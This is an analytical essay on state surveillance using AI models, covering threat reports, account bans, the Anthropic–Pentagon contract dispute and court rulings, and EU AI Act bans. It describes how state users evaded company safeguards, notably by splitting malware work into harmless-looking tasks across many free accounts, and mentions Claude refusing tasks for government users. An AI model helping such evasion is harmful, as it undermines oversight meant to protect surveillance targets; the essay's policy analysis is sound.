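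A neighbour who uses a model to analyse a woman's posts can do serious harm, for instance by publishing her address, but she can report the neighbour to the police. If a police officer uses the same model on her posts, she would have to report him to his own colleagues. If the model mistakes a sarcastic post for a threat, the neighbour forms a wrong opinion of her, while the officer may treat the post as grounds for arrest.

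| | Private person | Security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public posts and whatever the person can buy | The same, plus phone records, identity registers, border records and police cameras |
| Power to act | Can publish, complain or harass | Can summon, search, detain or cancel a visa |
| Legal risk | Prosecution or a lawsuit for stalking or hacking | Often has legal authority or immunity, and may keep the evidence secret |
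| Staff | Usually one person | Analysts, informers, patrols and contractors |
| Persistence | Ends when the person loses interest | Files pass from one official to the next for years |

The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform was a private person with a Claude subscription. Other subscribers could have asked for similar code, but they would have had no calls to analyse without access to the country's mobile networks.

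The distinction between state and private use is not absolute. A data broker may know more about people's movements than a poor country's police do, though it cannot detain anyone. Democracies also place limits on their officials that do not apply to private people. The First Amendment to the US constitution, for example, limits what the government may do about a person's speech. How much such rules protect someone depends on whether they find out about the surveillance and whether a court will hear their case.

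### Three routes to a model

State bodies get access to language models by opening consumer accounts, signing contracts with developers, or running open-weight models on their own machines.

| Route | Who can see the use | Who can stop it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | The AI company | The company, by closing the account | Prompts and answers, threat reports, traces online |
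| Government contract | The agency, and the company if the technical set-up allows it | The agency, a court, or a company that runs the servers or can end the contract | Contracts, official inventories, court filings |
| Open-weight model run locally | The agency and its contractors | The agency and those with authority over it | Server purchases, leaks, insiders' accounts |

State users are most exposed to the company when they use consumer accounts, because it holds every prompt, though it usually cannot see what they do with the answers. These users try to hide their purpose as well as their location. The Iranian who built malware against people inside the country used free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations and divided the project into small web-development tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently on these tasks than on openly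 malicious requests.

When a government uses a model under contract, the developer may see less than it sees of an ordinary customer's use. The best description is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot alter the model or shut it down once it is in place. It therefore has no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on military use.

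*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different arrangement with the Pentagon. The models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI employees with security clearance work alongside the government. This should allow the company to notice and block some violations. Microsoft was similarly able to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit because the unit depended on Microsoft's servers.

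An open-weight model on a police server sends nothing back to its developer. The police still need suitable hardware, which Geedge's researchers struggled to get, and the model may refuse some requests until an engineer retrains it. According to OpenAI, the Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. Yet Chinese operators also used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why. They may have thought it wrote better English, or individual employees may just have preferred it.

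Threat reports therefore cover the use of company-hosted models, which a careful agency has most reason to avoid. If companies get better at catching state users, those users may move to local models. The number of published cases could then fall, and outsiders might mistake this for a decline in surveillance. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that some users had already switched to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

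### Why the ban did not stop the system in Mali

Anthropic's ban did not affect the finished platform, because the intelligence service runs it on its own computers and a local model writes the dossiers.

The ban could still matter later. If a mobile operator changes the format of its records, someone has to repair the software, and the consultant can no longer ask Claude for help. But he could use another model or hire a programmer.

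A ban is more disruptive when an agency relies on the company's model for daily work. The Chinese state security bureau that used Claude to write briefings would have lost that tool at once. But the bureau had templates and a manual for the procedure, and its staff could try the same instructions on another model. The length of the interruption depends on how good the substitute is, and Anthropic has not reported what the bureau did next.

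### How much labour the models save

Uplift is how much more someone can do with AI than without it, or how much faster or more cheaply they can do it. The clearest example in the threat reports is the user who recruited informants in Syrian Arabic and would otherwise have needed an interpreter. The benefit to the consultant in Mali is harder to judge, since nobody knows how skilled he was or how well the platform works.

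ASPI's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, a commentary on the study by Ryan and colleagues, says AI tools have made it faster and cheaper than ever to control what people say in China. That is probably true of sorting posts, because software can scan far more of them than people can. But the study does not compare the total cost of censorship before and after language models.

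Klein thinks AI makes surveillance cheaper without much changing its targets. One possible reason is that officials rarely use a model to decide who is an enemy. They already have lists of dissidents, banned religious groups and petitioners, and they ask the model to produce more material about these targets.

The way companies detect state users could exaggerate this continuity. When Anthropic's investigators decide whether an account belongs to a state, they consider whether its targets match that state's known priorities, so they would find it harder to recognise a security service that had begun to watch a group it had never targeted before.

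Cheaper analysis can also affect more people within the same groups. Imagine an office with ten analysts who each work 40 hours a week, and a file on one person that takes 20 hours to compile by hand. (The figures are invented.)

| Method | Hours per file | Files per week |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 20 |
| With an open-weight model | 5 | 80 |
| With a commercial model | 4 | 100 |

The office could keep producing 20 files a week with only two analysts, or it could keep all ten and open files on people who merely shared posts by well-known dissidents, as well as on the dissidents themselves. In the second case, an official could truthfully say that the office still watches the same movement, although five times as many people would have a file. Officers would not visit all of them, because the model does not increase the number of officers on patrol.

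The example also shows that a ban might achieve little. The office produces five times as many files with the commercial model as it did by hand, but if the company closes the account, the analysts can switch to the open-weight model and still produce 80 files a week. According to Axios, all the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. If open-weight models can already do this kind of work, bans on consumer accounts will have little lasting effect.

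Researchers could measure part of this without helping a security service. They could give trained analysts files on fictional people and randomly assign each analyst to work by hand, with an open-weight model or with a commercial one. They would record how long the work took, including time spent checking the model's output. Graders who did not know which method was used would count errors, especially false accusations, because a system that falsely links someone to a terrorist group may save the agency time while doing more harm.

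Such an experiment would still not measure arrests. To study those, researchers would need an agency's own records from before and after it adopted a model, including staff hours, the number of people with files and what officers did about them. Agencies rarely release such records. One exception is Peter Hatch's testimony about how long analysts would have needed to review Canary Mission's list. It provides a rough figure for human work, but researchers would need to know how many analysts he had in mind.

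### Whether general access evens the balance

Defenders of general access point out that the same models help a government's opponents. A reporter can translate a police tender, search thousands of leaked documents or write a program to compare company registers. An exile group can publish in languages none of its members speak. A small newsroom may gain more than a large agency, since the agency could already afford translators and programmers.

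Journalists' use of the models is a good argument against reserving them for governments, but the two sides may not benefit equally. A journalist can apply a model only to material that someone has published or leaked. An intelligence service can apply it to millions of private calls, and a faster model makes an archive of that size more useful. The journalist also depends on editors, courts or voters to act on what she finds, so she gains most where those institutions work.

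The models also help some people more than others. The audits of Chinese models found them reluctant to help people organise, even peacefully. Company rules against profiling can obstruct legitimate work too. A reporter's requests for public information about secret police officers look much like an officer's requests for information about reporters. A company that blocked all such requests would hinder both, but the officer is more likely to have another source.

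Open-weight models protect governments and ordinary users in the same way. A journalist who runs a model on her own laptop doesn't send her questions to a company that a government could order to hand them over. A ban on downloadable models would take this protection from her, but a police force that had already copied the files would still have them.

### Company rules and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon is looser than its general ban on profiling people without their consent. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's rules therefore protect a foreign critic of the US government less when the Pentagon compiles a file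 on her than when a private user does.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be allowed to buy location data, shopping records and browsing histories. A model could combine these records for a whole city, which analysts could once do for only a few people. Allowing "all lawful uses" would permit this if no law forbids it.

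The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful government decisions. One official said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called to ask permission each time. The objection is a serious one, because voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. But Congress may never have considered what AI can do with purchased data, so some uses of that data may be lawful only because nobody has yet decided whether they should be.

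Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. That day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply chain risk". The next day OpenAI published parts of its agreement with the Pentagon. After widespread criticism, the two sides agreed to add stricter wording on surveillance but had not formally signed it as of 3 March, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

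| | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with exceptions | All lawful purposes, with exceptions |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased personal data |
| Intelligence agencies | Allowed some foreign intelligence work | Agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement |
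| Company's view of the use | None once the model is in place | Filters on cloud servers and cleared staff |
| Response to a breach | No technical means of stopping it | Can end the contract, and says its filters can enforce the limits |

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is plausible for enforcement, because OpenAI can update its filters, while Anthropic cannot see the prompts. OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so that a later change in the law would not loosen its limits.

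The clause's wording leaves more room for dispute. It forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but US law lets the NSA collect Americans' messages incidentally while targeting foreigners abroad, and search some of them afterwards. US surveillance law also generally counts only citizens and permanent residents as "U.S. persons", so the clause might not cover a foreign student at a protest. The published excerpts do not settle which rule applies if OpenAI's filters block a use the Pentagon considers lawful.

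The contract is also only with the Pentagon, so it places no limits on immigration agencies, which belong to a different department and have carried out most of the documented American surveillance of protesters.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each label in a separate court. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the labels. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company.

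Lin found it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, after the formal decision, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Her order cited news reports that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the label reasonable after Anthropic refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges thought the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term rather than the company's support for regulating AI.

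The judges also saw the technical risk differently. The majority in Washington worried that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks for government users. Lin treated as undisputed that Anthropic could not switch off a model it had delivered. She attributed one set of refusals, at a public health agency, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company stepping in.

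Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, based on three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the government. Until a court overturns the second label, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude for the work the label covers.

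Neither ruling decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers freely, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A company's refusal therefore protects the public only if its competitors also refuse or its model is much better than theirs.

Government buyers are trying to use standard contract terms to override vendors' limits on how they use AI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, proposed a clause under which an AI system could not refuse an analysis because of its vendor's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts says the clause targeted safeguards such as the instructions a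 vendor places around a model, and would not have required retraining. The original draft also gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose. A later revision narrowed that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

Some proposals would increase oversight. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). ASPI wants democracies to stop buying politically filtered models, protect people who test for hidden filters, and require companies to disclose those filters. These measures would reveal more about what vendors sell than about what an agency does with a model on its own servers.

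### The European Union's bans and Hungary

The EU's AI Act restricts uses of AI regardless of how an agency obtained the model. Since February 2025 it has banned several practices that appear in this field:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality or traits
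- building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage
- using biometric data to infer people's political opinions, religion or race, with an exception for some police work

The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use normally needs advance approval from a court or an independent authority.

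These bans do not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. A domestic intelligence service could therefore use a system that the Act bars the police from using. The exclusion ends if the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a secret service is using a system for national security or for law enforcement.

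Hungary's 2025 law on Pride events concerns the EU AI Act's rules for police more than its national security exclusion, since fining people for attending a march is law enforcement. Identifying marchers with live facial recognition would break the Act's ban, because attendance is not on its list of serious crimes. It is less clear what counts as live. Hungarian police can send pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. If the institute does this days later, the ban does not apply. The Act treats a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not set a limit in minutes or hours. Other rules in the Act restrict delayed searches, including a requirement for a link to a crime or a missing person, but they take effect later than the bans.

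Well over 100,000 people took part in Budapest Pride on 28 June 2025, although the police had banned it. In July, the police announced that they would not fine those who had attended. As a result, no marcher had a fine to challenge in a case that could have decided whether using facial recognition to identify marchers broke the AI Act.
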